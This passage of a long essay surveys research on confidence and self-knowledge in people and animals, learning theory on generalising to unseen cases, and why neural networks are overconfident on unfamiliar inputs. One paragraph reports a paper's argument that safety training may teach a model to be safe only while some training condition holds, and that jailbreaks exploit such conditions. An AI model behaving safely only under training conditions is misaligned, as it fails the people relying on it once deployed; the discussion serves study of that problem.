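On this account, the feeling of knowing is a prediction from past experience. It works because what comes to mind is usually right, and it can fail without warning where that stops being true. Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter found a similar failure in arithmetic in 1992. People practised unfamiliar sums until they could remember some of the answers. On each trial they had less than a second to say whether they would recall the answer or work it out. When the experimenters kept a well-practised pair of numbers but changed the operation, people still tended to say they would recall the answer. The familiar numbers had produced a feeling of knowing, although people had never seen that problem.

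### Confidence with and without feedback

In *Calibration of Probabilities* (1982), Sarah Lichtenstein, Baruch Fischhoff and Lawrence Phillips reviewed two decades of research on confidence. Studies usually found that people were overconfident, most of all on the hardest questions. In one experiment, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked Harvard students to give ranges for quantities they didn't know, such as the number of eggs produced in the United States in a year. The ranges were supposed to be wide enough that the truth would fall outside them only 2% of the time, but it did so about 40% of the time. After the students had seen how badly they had done, the figure was still above 20%.

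In 1977, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested people on a less familiar task, judging whether children's drawings were by European or Asian children. Hardly anyone has practice at this, and a person who realised that could have given their confidence as 50% every time. Participants were right on about 53% of the drawings, but their average confidence was about 68%.

Weather forecasters were the exception. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler examined nearly 25,000 forecasts of rain in Chicago and found that, at almost every level of confidence, it rained about as often as the forecasters said it would. Physicians in a study by Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead (1981) were much less reliable. They estimated the chance of pneumonia in 1,531 patients who had come to a clinic with a cough, and X-rays then showed which patients had it. Of the patients the doctors gave a nearly 90% chance of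 pneumonia, fewer than one in five had it.

Forecasters predict the same kind of event every day, starting from the output of weather models, and learn the result within hours. Doctors see a mixture of complaints and may never hear how a patient fared. They may also exaggerate the chance of a disease that would be dangerous to miss, so some of the gap in calibration could reflect caution rather than poor self-knowledge. The forecasters' record still shows that people can become well calibrated under favourable conditions. But the nearly 25,000 forecasts were for ordinary days, so they do not establish how well calibrated the forecasters would be when faced with a kind of storm that none of them had seen.

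### Whether the least skilled are the least aware

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested Cornell University students on humour, grammar and logic, and asked them to estimate how they ranked. Students in the bottom quarter scored on average at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at about the 62nd. The best students placed themselves somewhat too low. Kruger and Dunning argued that giving a right answer takes largely the same skill as recognising one, so people who lack that skill also lack the means to find out. In support, they reported that the weakest students judged their earlier test papers more accurately after a short lesson in logic.

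Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller objected in 2002 that most of the pattern could be a statistical artefact. If students had no idea how well they did and all guessed the 65th percentile, the bottom quarter would appear to overrate themselves by more than 50 points, because their true average is 12.5 by definition. The top quarter, whose true average is 87.5, would appear to underrate themselves by more than 20. The graph would show the same lines even though the weakest students were no less perceptive than the strongest.

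Later studies disagreed about whether the weakest performers are especially poor at judging their own ability. In 2008 Joyce Ehrlinger, with Kruger, Dunning and others, corrected for the unreliability of the tests and still found that the weakest performers greatly overestimated themselves. In 2020 Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski compared the measured and self-rated intelligence of 929 people and found the two about equally related at every level of ability, which counts against a special deficit among the weakest. Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths replied in 2021 with grammar and logic tests on thousands of people. Their results best fitted a model in which weak performers were less able to tell whether an individual answer was right.

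The objection does not show that people know their own limits. In the artefact's most extreme form, everyone guesses the same percentile, so nobody's estimate contains any information about their rank. The remaining dispute is whether unskilled people are worse than everyone else at judging their own ability.

### Dolphins, monkeys and a better measure

Animals cannot report confidence, but they can decline a test. In 1995 J. David Smith and colleagues trained a bottlenose dolphin to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone. A third paddle let it skip the trial and move to an easier one. The dolphin used the third paddle mostly for tones just below 2,100 hertz, which it often confused with the high tone. People doing the same task behaved similarly.

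The dolphin could simply have learned which paddle brought the most reward for tones of a certain pitch, without monitoring its own uncertainty. Robert Hampton's experiment with two rhesus monkeys, published in 2001, was harder to explain that way. A monkey saw a picture, waited, and then chose whether to take a memory test before the test appeared. It got a peanut for a right answer, nothing for a wrong one, and an ordinary food pellet for declining. On a third of the trials, Hampton made the monkeys take the test. They were more accurate on the tests they had chosen than on the compulsory ones. On occasional trials he showed no picture, so there was nothing to remember, and both monkeys declined more often.

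People can tell their right answers from their wrong ones more easily when a task is easy, so comparing self-knowledge across people and tasks requires a measure that difficulty does not distort. Signal detection theory provides a basis for one. Each stimulus is assumed to produce an inner impression that varies by chance, and d′ is the distance between the average impressions from two kinds of stimulus, in standard deviations. An unbiased observer with a d′ of 1.5 classifies about 77% of stimuli correctly. In 2012 Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau introduced meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings a person gave. A ratio of meta-d′ to d′ of 1 would mean that the person's confidence reflects all the information behind her answers. If the observer above has a meta-d′ of 0.9, her ratio is 0.6, and her confidence reflects only part of that information.

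Self-knowledge varies even among people who perform equally well. In 2010 Stephen Fleming and colleagues gave 32 people a visual task and kept adjusting its difficulty so that everyone got about 71% right. Some people's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones much better than others' did.

### Noticing that something is of a new kind

Nearly all of these experiments concern doubt about hard items of a familiar kind. The dolphin had heard thousands of tones, and the quiz-takers knew what a general-knowledge question was. The argument for leaving strange cases to people depends on a different ability, recognising that a situation is not of a familiar kind. A person could have one ability without the other. Hampton's blank trials came closest to testing the second, but the monkeys were still using a familiar apparatus and had a familiar option to decline the test.

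People are very good at telling new pictures from ones they have seen. In 1970 Lionel Standing, Jerry Conezio and Ralph Haber showed volunteers more than 2,500 photographs over several days, then showed them pairs of one old and one new photograph. The volunteers picked the old one about 90% of the time. But they knew that every pair contained a new picture, and their only task was to compare the two.

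People who are busy with one task can miss something strange in plain view. In *Gorillas in Our Midst* (1999), Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked 192 people to count basketball passes in a short film. During the game, a woman with an umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked across the scene, and 46% of the viewers did not notice. Experts can miss such things too. In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into lung scans and asked 24 radiologists to search for nodules. Twenty of them missed the gorilla, although eye-tracking showed that most of those twenty had looked straight at it. The test was artificial, but radiologists and plant operators often have to search for one thing while something else appears.

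A situation can also be new because nobody has listed its cause. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine faults and vandalism) and a seventh for all other problems. People estimated how many of every hundred failures belonged to each branch, and those given the full diagram put about 8 under "all other problems".

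Another group saw a diagram that left out the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. The first group had assigned about 39 failures to these three branches, so the second should have put about 47 under "all other problems", but they put 14. When the researchers removed the other three branches instead, the figure should have been about 61, but it was 23. Experienced car mechanics noticed more of what was missing than the students did, but they still put about 22 under "all other problems" when the full diagram implied 44.

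Edward Hirt and John Castellan argued in 1988 that some of the effect comes from how people sort causes. Someone who thinks of a faulty starter motor and finds no branch for it may put it under the battery instead of under other problems. If so, the mechanics would have forgotten less than it appears, but they would still have made a mistake about novelty by fitting a missing cause into an existing category. The stream-insect classifier made a similar mistake when it assigned twigs to one of its 54 groups.

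### The false alarm of September 1983

The best-known story in favour of human judgement took place in a bunker south of Moscow just after midnight on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer for the satellites that watched for American missile launches. The system reported one launch and then four more, and it rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He told them it was a false alarm, and no missiles arrived. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames.

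Petrov gave several reasons in later interviews. He thought a country starting a nuclear war would not begin with five missiles. The satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it, and the ground radars had detected nothing. He was also an engineer who knew the system well, not only an operator trained to follow its instructions. This is close to a broken-leg case, because he overruled the program using knowledge about wars and about the machine that the program did not contain.

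The episode shows that a person can do this under great pressure, but not how often people do. By his own account Petrov was far from certain, and if the five missiles had been real, the same reasoning would have delayed a true warning. Much of what we know about his thinking comes from his own recollections years later. A different report might not have led to war, because the decision to retaliate belonged to others. People retell the story because it ended well, so collecting more stories like it would not give us a success rate.

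The opposite happened on 3 July 1988, when the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew had been fighting small boats and believed that a military aircraft was diving towards them. Investigators later recovered data from the ship's computers showing that the aircraft was climbing. The system had the right information, but the frightened crew overrode it with an interpretation that fitted their expectations.

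### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

By the 2000s psychologists had evidence of both poor and remarkable expert judgement, and two of them tried to explain the difference. Daniel Kahneman, who admired Meehl, had spent his career studying errors of intuition. Gary Klein had studied firefighters, nurses and others who make good decisions quickly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they reported that after several years of trying to disagree, they mostly agreed.

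Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with feedback, to learn those cues. Chess players and firefighters can meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters cannot, because their environment offers too few reliable cues. An expert's confidence does not show that an intuition is reliable, since people feel just as sure of intuitions that have no basis. Kahneman and Klein also observed that professionals often have skill at some parts of their work and none at others, without knowing which parts are which.

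A new kind of situation fails the second condition because nobody has practised on it. Experience can still help an expert see that something is wrong. Klein had described a fire commander whose crew was spraying water on what looked like a simple kitchen fire. The flames did not die down as expected, the room was too hot and the fire was strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in a basement that he did not know existed. He could tell from his experience of ordinary fires that this one was behaving differently, but not why. He did not need to know why, because leaving the building was safe whatever the cause. Petrov, however, had to say whether the missiles were real, and recognising that the warning looked odd was not enough to settle that.

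## What learning theory says about unseen cases, from the 1990s on

Petrov had to decide what a warning meant when nothing quite like it had happened before. Philosophers have discussed the general problem since the 18th century, when David Hume argued that every inference from past to future assumes that the future will resemble the past. Experience cannot justify this assumption, because any appeal to experience already relies on it.

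Nelson Goodman showed in 1955 that the assumption that the future will resemble the past is also too vague to use. He invented the word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two rules predict different colours for the first emerald examined after the date. A learner therefore has to choose in which respects to expect the future to resemble the past, and as *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) points out, induction does not justify that choice either.

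### A theorem about bowls of oatmeal

In the 1990s David Wolpert formalised this difficulty in the no-free-lunch theorems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain them with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. Each kind is either tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for which kinds are tasty. A learner tries six kinds, finds none of them tasty, and must predict the other two, A and B. Four of the 256 rules fit what it has tasted. The table shows how many mistakes three guesses would contain under each of those four rules.

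| The true rule | Guess: neither is tasty | Guess: both are tasty | Guess: only B is tasty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is tasty | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Only B is tasty | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only A is tasty | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both are tasty | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The learner that continues the pattern gets half the unseen kinds wrong on average, and so does the one that predicts the opposite. This holds whatever the six tasted bowls were like, so averaged over all 256 rules, no learning method does better than a coin toss on the unseen kinds. Wolpert concluded that, without further assumptions, engineers have as much formal justification for picking the rule that did worst on held-back data as for picking the one that did best.

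The theorem counts only mistakes on cases outside the training set. Most learning theory also counts mistakes on training cases that turn up again, where a learner can do well just by memorising the answers.

### Why the world is not a uniform draw

The averages in the table give all four rules equal weight, and critics attacked this step first. If every labelling of the unseen bowls is equally likely, the next bowl is always a fifty-fifty bet, however many bowls the learner has tried. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) states that learning is impossible in such a scenario. But the real world has regularities, so a method that looks for them can beat one that doesn't. Wolpert agreed that some algorithms do better in practice, but claimed that nobody could prove this without making assumptions about the world.

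A learner's expectations also have to match the regularities that exist. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes that even some unequal weightings of the possible rules leave every algorithm with the same average performance. Wolpert made the need for a match precise when he restated his results in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020). In his formulation, how well a learner generalises depends on how closely its estimates match the real probabilities of the different rules, given the data.

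Wolpert thought the user of an algorithm had to show that it suits the world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he never justified his own equal weights. They keep a weaker result that needs no weights: every method that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well. Every such method therefore has an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some rules over others. They add that many standard methods take this preference as a separate input, called a model, and that theory can then show that the method does nearly as well as the model allows. A learner that fits straight lines, for example, is guaranteed to find nearly the best line for cases like its examples, but the user is responsible for judging whether the true relationship is a line.

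None of this gives people an advantage over programs. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that the theorems cover only exact procedures, which may not include everyday human reasoning. But the averages in the table are the same whoever fills in the guesses. A person who has tasted six bowls can beat a coin toss on the other two only by knowing something else, such as that people tend to prefer their oatmeal hot. A programmer could give a program the same information.

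### Whether an error is the algorithm's fault

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, show that it is circular to justify a bias, such as a preference for simple rules, by its success on many earlier problems. Choosing a method by its record is itself learning from examples, so the same counting argument applies to the sequence of problems. To show that the argument also covers evolution, they imagine creatures whose wiring is chosen uniformly at random from all possible rules, and which die if they give a wrong answer. The creatures that survive the first three days do no better than chance on the fourth.

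The main example uses the numbers 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps round at 19 as a clock's does at 12. An unknown rule leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged. Most people would guess that it also leaves 0 unchanged, but the rule x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fits the same three examples and turns 0 into 9. About 288 quintillion rules fit, and they are split equally among the 19 possible answers for 0.

Ebtekar and colleagues use Solomonoff induction, a method Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, to favour the obvious rule. It treats every possible computer program as a candidate explanation of the data. Each program's starting weight halves with every extra bit of its length, so short programs count for most. The method then reduces the weight of programs that predicted the data badly, and its forecast is a weighted average of the programs' predictions.

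An old objection is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in, and someone could design a language in which "grue" is shorter than "green". Ebtekar and colleagues answer by measuring length from the learner's "information vantage point", with access to everything it can already look up, including existing languages, software and data. They prove that a rival can beat this predictor only by about the amount of information about the answers already in the rival's own code. The proof uses a measure of error under which a predictor does best by reporting its actual probabilities, and it does not carry over to a plain count of mistakes. The proof also shows only that no realistic rival would do much better, so both could still be wrong.

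The same paper uses this ideal predictor to judge whether an error is the algorithm's fault. Image classifiers often tell water birds from land birds by the water in the background. If the ideal predictor would avoid this mistake when given the same photographs, a better algorithm might avoid it too. Otherwise, the algorithm is not at fault, and engineers need to find out what people know about birds that the photographs do not contain.

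The answer depends on the training photographs. If every water bird in them is on water and every land bird is on land, "water bird" and "bird in front of water" fit the examples equally well, as "green" and "grue" do. A few photographs of ducks in fields would separate the two rules, and a learner that still relied on the background would be failing to use evidence it had. So far, this is more a way to frame the question than a test, because no computer can calculate Solomonoff's predictions exactly.

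Ebtekar and colleagues see the same ambiguity in efforts to make AI systems safe. If engineers train a system on safe responses and some condition holds throughout training, the examples fit "safe" and "safe while the condition holds, dangerous otherwise" equally well. The condition may then fail in use. The researchers suggest that most jailbreaks, prompts that get round a chatbot's safety training, create situations where such a condition fails.

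### Reweighting the cases one has

Theory is more useful when the new cases are of the same kinds as the training cases but occur in different proportions. The standard correction is to reweight the training cases to match the new proportions, which would mean counting each of the driving system's night scenes fifty times. The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed this method in 2000.

Suppose a finished program is wrong on 5% of cases from one group of patients and 30% of cases from another. At a hospital where the groups make up 90% and 10% of patients, its overall error is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%. At a hospital with equal numbers of each, its overall error is 17.5%, although its error rate within each group is the same.

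An engineer at the first hospital can predict the higher figure without any diagnoses from the second, provided she knows the new proportions and the error rate within each group stays the same. Among 1,000 of her own test cases, 900 are from the larger group, with 45 errors, and 100 are from the smaller, with 30. She weights each case by its group's new share divided by its old share, which is 50/90, or about 0.56, for the larger group and 50/10, or 5, for the smaller. The weighted errors are 25 and 150, for a total of 175 in 1,000. If she uses the same weights in training, errors on the group that has become more common will count for more.

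Weighting makes the estimate noisier, because most of her figure now rests on 100 patients. By a standard approximation, her 1,000 weighted cases give an estimate about as precise as 360 unweighted ones would. For the driving system in which night scenes rise from 1% to 50%, 1,000 weighted scenes are equivalent to only about 40 unweighted ones.

Reweighting cannot help if the second hospital also treats a third group that is absent from the training data. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) observes that such gaps are typical of many modern machine learning problems, where each input has a great many features. The engineer can still calculate limits on the overall error rate. If the three groups make up 40%, 40% and 20% of patients, and errors in the two familiar groups affect 14% of all patients, the overall error rate is between 14% and 34%. She cannot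 tell from her data which end of that range is more likely.

### A bound on the error in a new place

A more general result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They considered a learner that has plenty of labelled examples from an old distribution and only unlabelled inputs from a new one. Their bound, leaving out a correction for limited samples, is

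error on new cases ≤ error on old cases + distance + joint error.

Engineers can estimate the error on old cases from held-back examples. The distance measures how much the old and new inputs differ in ways this family of rules can detect. Any two rules in the family disagree on some fraction of old inputs and some fraction of new ones, and the distance is the largest gap between those two fractions for any pair of rules. Measuring it requires no labels, because one can see whether two rules disagree about an input without knowing the right answer. In practice, engineers approximate the distance by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier can hardly do so, the distance is small.

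The joint error is the lowest total error, on the old cases plus the new ones, that any single rule can achieve. In the paper's example, a company trains a spam filter on the mail of existing users and gives it to a new user. The joint error is small if one filter could serve everybody, but large if the new user wants the newsletters that everyone else reports as spam. Nobody can estimate it without labels from the new user, so in practice people assume that it is small.

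With an old error of 5%, a distance of 10 percentage points and a joint error of 3%, the new error is at most 18%. If the joint error were 90%, the bound would exceed 100%, so any error rate would satisfy it.

The correction for limited samples can also be large. It depends on the complexity of the family of rules, which is the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. For a simple family with a complexity of 10, and 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each distribution, the correction at 95% confidence is about 57 percentage points. With a million inputs from each, it is still about 7 points. The bound is therefore more useful for understanding what success depends on than for predicting an error rate.

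### What no algorithm can guarantee

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked whether a better algorithm could work without some of these conditions. In one of their examples, given here in round numbers, the old cases are the odd numbers from 1 to 99, for which the right answer is always "no", and the new cases are the even numbers from 2 to 100, for which it is always "yes". The learner may use any rule that answers "yes" below some cut-off and "no" from the cut-off up.

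A learner trained on the odd numbers will put its cut-off at the bottom, answer "no" to everything, and be wrong on every new case. Yet the problem looks easy by most of the usual checks. No number has two different answers, so the relation between input and answer has not changed. The old and new numbers are so evenly mixed that the distance between them is only 2 percentage points. Each set also has a cut-off that classifies it perfectly. But the joint error is 100%, because no single cut-off works for both sets.

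The general theorem covers every algorithm that has no labels from the new distribution. Even if the relation between input and answer stays the same, such an algorithm can still fail when only the distance between the distributions is small, or only the joint error is. It needs both to be small, and it can't check the joint error without those labels.

A learner also can't really check the assumption that inputs and labels are related in the same way in the old and new data. When the possible inputs far outnumber the examples, the same input will hardly ever appear in both samples, and without a shared input, any labels are consistent with the assumption. Reweighting the training examples to resemble the new data isn't a reliable remedy. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* describes pairs of problems that look the same in the training data, where reweighting helps greatly in one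 and does great harm in the other. Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the range of possible inputs grows, although most of them can be unlabelled examples, which are easy to collect.

These are worst cases, and real problems seldom have answers that alternate between odd and even numbers. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues accept that people, animals and programs clearly apply what they have learned in new settings. Their theorem shows that this success depends on some similarity between the old and new settings, and that labels from the old setting and inputs from the new one cannot establish that similarity.

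### Shortcuts and underspecification

Researchers call background water a shortcut, meaning a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but has no lasting connection with it. Learners pick up shortcuts because the usual fitting procedure minimises average error, using any feature that lowers it. Suppose the background matches the bird in 95% of the training photographs, while the bird's shape is clear enough to identify it in only 90%. A learner that has to choose one feature will choose the background, and it will also score higher that way on held-back photographs from the same source. In a collection where half the birds are in front of the wrong background, its accuracy falls to 50%, while a learner that used shape would still get 90%.

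In that example, the rule that worked better in new places scored worse in testing. Often the good and bad rules score the same, a problem D'Amour and colleagues named underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified when it can produce many predictors that do equally well on held-back data, so that incidental details determine which one the engineer gets. The genetic predictors of eye pressure were one case. In another, the researchers trained models to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random numbers that set the models' starting point. The models were about equally accurate on familiar cameras, but their accuracy varied much more on a type of camera absent from training.

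More test data from the familiar cameras would not have shown which model to use, so D'Amour and colleagues recommended testing models on deliberately changed cases, such as images from another camera. This can expose a bad model before it does harm, but only if a tester thinks of the change, and testers, like programmers, cannot foresee everything.

### Relations that hold everywhere

Many researchers hope to avoid shortcuts by looking for relations that stay the same from place to place. For example, a duck has webbed feet wherever it is photographed, even though the background changes. A learner trained on photographs from several countries can keep the features whose connection with the answer is stable across them and discard the rest. Causal relations are natural candidates because a mechanism often keeps working when its surroundings change.

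Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, set out the assumptions behind this approach. The place may affect the answer only through the features, and the relation between the chosen features and the answer must be the same in every place, including those that supplied no data. A learner can compare the places it has seen, and several places provide more evidence than one, but it can't compare them with a place it hasn't seen.

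Stability does not prove causation, either. Paul and colleagues discuss Steve Horvath's predictor, which estimates a person's age from chemical marks on DNA. It was designed to work across many tissues and has performed well on new groups of people, though less well on some ethnic groups outside its training data. The marks change as a person ages, but they do not cause the person's age. The relation can therefore be stable and useful without giving any reason to think that altering the marks would make anyone younger.

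Another approach trains a neural network to represent old and new inputs so that they look alike, in the hope that a rule learned on the old ones will work on both. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues gave a counterexample in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. The old inputs lie between −1 and 0, and the answer is "yes" for the upper half of them. The new inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the answer is "yes" for the lower half. One rule, "yes between −0.5 and 1.5", is right about all of them. A network can make the two sets match by adding 1 to the old inputs and subtracting 1 from the new ones. Both sets then run from 0 to 1, but their answers are opposite, so a rule that is perfect on the old cases is wrong on every new one. Matching the inputs reduced the distance in Ben-David's bound to zero but raised the joint error from zero to 100%.

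The doctor in Meehl's story also assumes that a causal relation will hold in a new case. This assumption is better grounds for a prediction than a pattern in past trips to the cinema, but it can still fail after a long run of success, as Newton's law of gravitation did with Mercury's orbit.

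## Neural networks that are confident about inputs they have never seen, from 2014 on

A neural network passes its input through layers of units, each of which multiplies numbers by adjustable weights and adds them up. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score for each class in its training data. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If an insect classifier gives scores of 2, 1 and 0 to caddisfly, stonefly and mayfly, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%.

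The probabilities for the three insects add up to 100% whatever the input is, even a photograph of a twig, so the formula has no option for "none of these". Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of −8, −9 and −10 would give the same 67%, 24% and 9%, and the output doesn't show whether the evidence for all three insects was strong or weak.

Dietterich separates known unknowns, which are uncertainties that a program's model covers, from unknown unknowns, which the model leaves out. This classifier's 67% applies to whether an insect is a caddisfly or a stonefly, which is a known unknown, but not to the twig, which is an unknown unknown.

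### Near-total confidence in meaningless pictures

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that a network would classify with high confidence even though they resembled nothing. Their program made random changes to a population of images and kept any image that raised the network's confidence in some class. A network for handwritten digits soon gave 99.99% confidence to images that looked like static. A network trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, was harder to fool with static, but the search still reached 99% confidence for 45 classes. When the program evolved regular patterns instead, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 88%.

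Many of the patterns contained some feature of the class the network assigned them to. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. A classifier only has to learn what separates its classes, and orange on blue may be enough to separate a starfish from the other 999 classes.

People did not recognise these images, but the comparison is not quite fair to the networks. The search had access to the network's confidence at every step, and nobody ran such a search against a person. People could also answer that they saw nothing, an option the network did not have. In 2019 Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone required people to choose between labels for fooling images, and people usually picked the label the computer had given.

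Nguyen and his co-authors tried to fix the problem by adding a "none of these" class and filling it with fooling images. For the ImageNet network, the median confidence that new searches could reach fell from 88% to 12%. The fix failed for the digit network, where searches still found new images with 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds of retraining. The retrained ImageNet network also put 45 of 70 computer-generated pictures into the new class, although people had bred those pictures to look like recognisable objects. It had apparently learned to recognise the style of the software that drew them, which is narrower than "none of these".

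### Overconfidence on familiar pictures

Networks were also overconfident on ordinary test images. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) grouped each network's answers by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. On a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the average gap was 4.9 percentage points for an older five-layer network and 16.5 points for a newer, more accurate one with 110 layers.

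The usual training penalty is a likely cause of this overconfidence. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer, so it keeps falling as that probability rises, even after the network has chosen correctly. Raising the probability of a correct answer from 90% to 99% cuts the penalty from 0.105 to 0.010. A large network can therefore classify nearly all its training examples correctly and still lower the penalty by becoming more confident. In one training run, the network's error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the penalty on the full test set rose. Guo and colleagues do not claim to have proved the cause.

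Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every score by a single number chosen on held-back data, which never changes the chosen class. If the scores of two classes differ by 4, the confidence is 98%, and dividing the scores by 2 lowers it to 88%. Temperature scaling cut the newer network's gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.5 points to 1.3, but it assumes that the training, held-back and test data all come from the same distribution.

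### Why confidence grows with distance

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that temperature scaling cannot prevent overconfidence far from the data. Their theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which are used in many image classifiers and output their input if positive and zero otherwise.

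Each unit is either on, passing its input along unchanged, or off. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies and adds, so every class score is a linear function of the input. A network with N units has at most 2ᴺ patterns of on and off, so it divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions.

Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers moves it outward along a straight line. The line can't return to a region it has left, because the regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points of a region stays inside it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on, each class score changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes tie for the highest rate, the class with the highest rate eventually takes the lead. Its lead then grows steadily, and the probability that softmax gives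 it approaches 100%.

If there are two classes and the lead grows by 1 for each unit of distance, the confidence at distance d is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). The last column shows the effect of a temperature of 2.

| Distance | Confidence | Confidence after dividing scores by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 62% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 92% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.3% |
| 20 | 99.9999998% | 99.995% |

Far from its training examples, the network extrapolates along a straight line, like the line fitted to x² between 0 and 1, and softmax converts the growing scores into growing confidence. The derivation holds whether or not the winning class is right. Temperature scaling only increases the distance at which the network reaches a given level of confidence.

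The theorem does not strictly apply to photographs, because pixel values are bounded and an image cannot be scaled up without limit. To test how much this matters, Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories was 99.9% confident. They always reached that confidence, with a median scaling factor of about 8. Most of the resulting images had pixel values outside the permitted range, so the researchers clipped those values to fit. The network was still more than 95% confident about 99.9% of the images.

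### Treating low confidence as a warning

A network can be overconfident everywhere and still be less confident about strange inputs than about familiar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested the simplest form of novelty detection, which flags an input when its highest class probability falls below a threshold. Their digit classifier had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, but 90% of the time it was more confident about a randomly chosen digit than about a randomly chosen noise image. A network for classifying small photographs was more confident about the kind of image it was trained on than about a mixture of noise and unrelated scenes 96% of the time. The quiz-taker who gave 80% to all her wrong answers showed the same combination of poor calibration and useful sensitivity.

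The method was weakest on inputs that differed only slightly from the training data. A program trained on *Wall Street Journal* articles to label parts of speech gave higher confidence to newspaper text than to tweets in 80% of comparisons, but higher than to weblogs in only 61%, where chance would give 50%. Its average confidence on the weblogs was 93%.

A network's confidence can usually be higher for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones and still be a poor way to detect the unfamiliar ones. Hein's team measured how well confidence separated the ten familiar kinds of photograph from photographs of house numbers. When a familiar photograph was compared with a house number, the familiar one received the higher confidence 85% of the time. But a threshold low enough to accept 95% of the familiar photographs also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

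Later detectors use information that softmax discards. In 2020 Weitang Liu and colleagues proposed the energy score, which is based on the logarithm of the total that softmax divides by. Softmax treats scores of 2, 1 and 0 the same as scores of −8, −9 and −10, but this logarithm is 2.4 for the first set and −7.6 for the second. In their tests on a photograph classifier, the energy score reduced the share of unfamiliar images that passed as familiar by 18 percentage points on average. It can fail far from the training data, where, as the derivation above shows, the winning score often rises without limit. The energy score then rates a remote input as more familiar than any training example.

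Distance scores are calculated from the numbers in the network's last hidden layer, called features. In 2018 Kimin Lee and colleagues calculated the average features of each class and flagged inputs that were far from every average. They used the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as larger in directions where the training examples vary less. These scores can miss new objects because training keeps the information that separates the known classes and may discard what distinguishes a new object from them. For example, an unfamiliar beetle can have the features of a stonefly if the two differ only in ways that were not needed to tell the known classes apart.

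Dietterich's group screened inputs with a separate anomaly detector before they reached the classifier. In one test, the detector was trained on the letters A and B and had to flag C to Z. To miss fewer than 5% of the new letters, it had to reject half of the As and Bs. Dietterich notes that detection is easier if the system can wait and compare a recent batch of inputs with an earlier one, since a batch may show a change that isn't visible in any single input. But the classifier will already have labelled those inputs by the time the change is detected.

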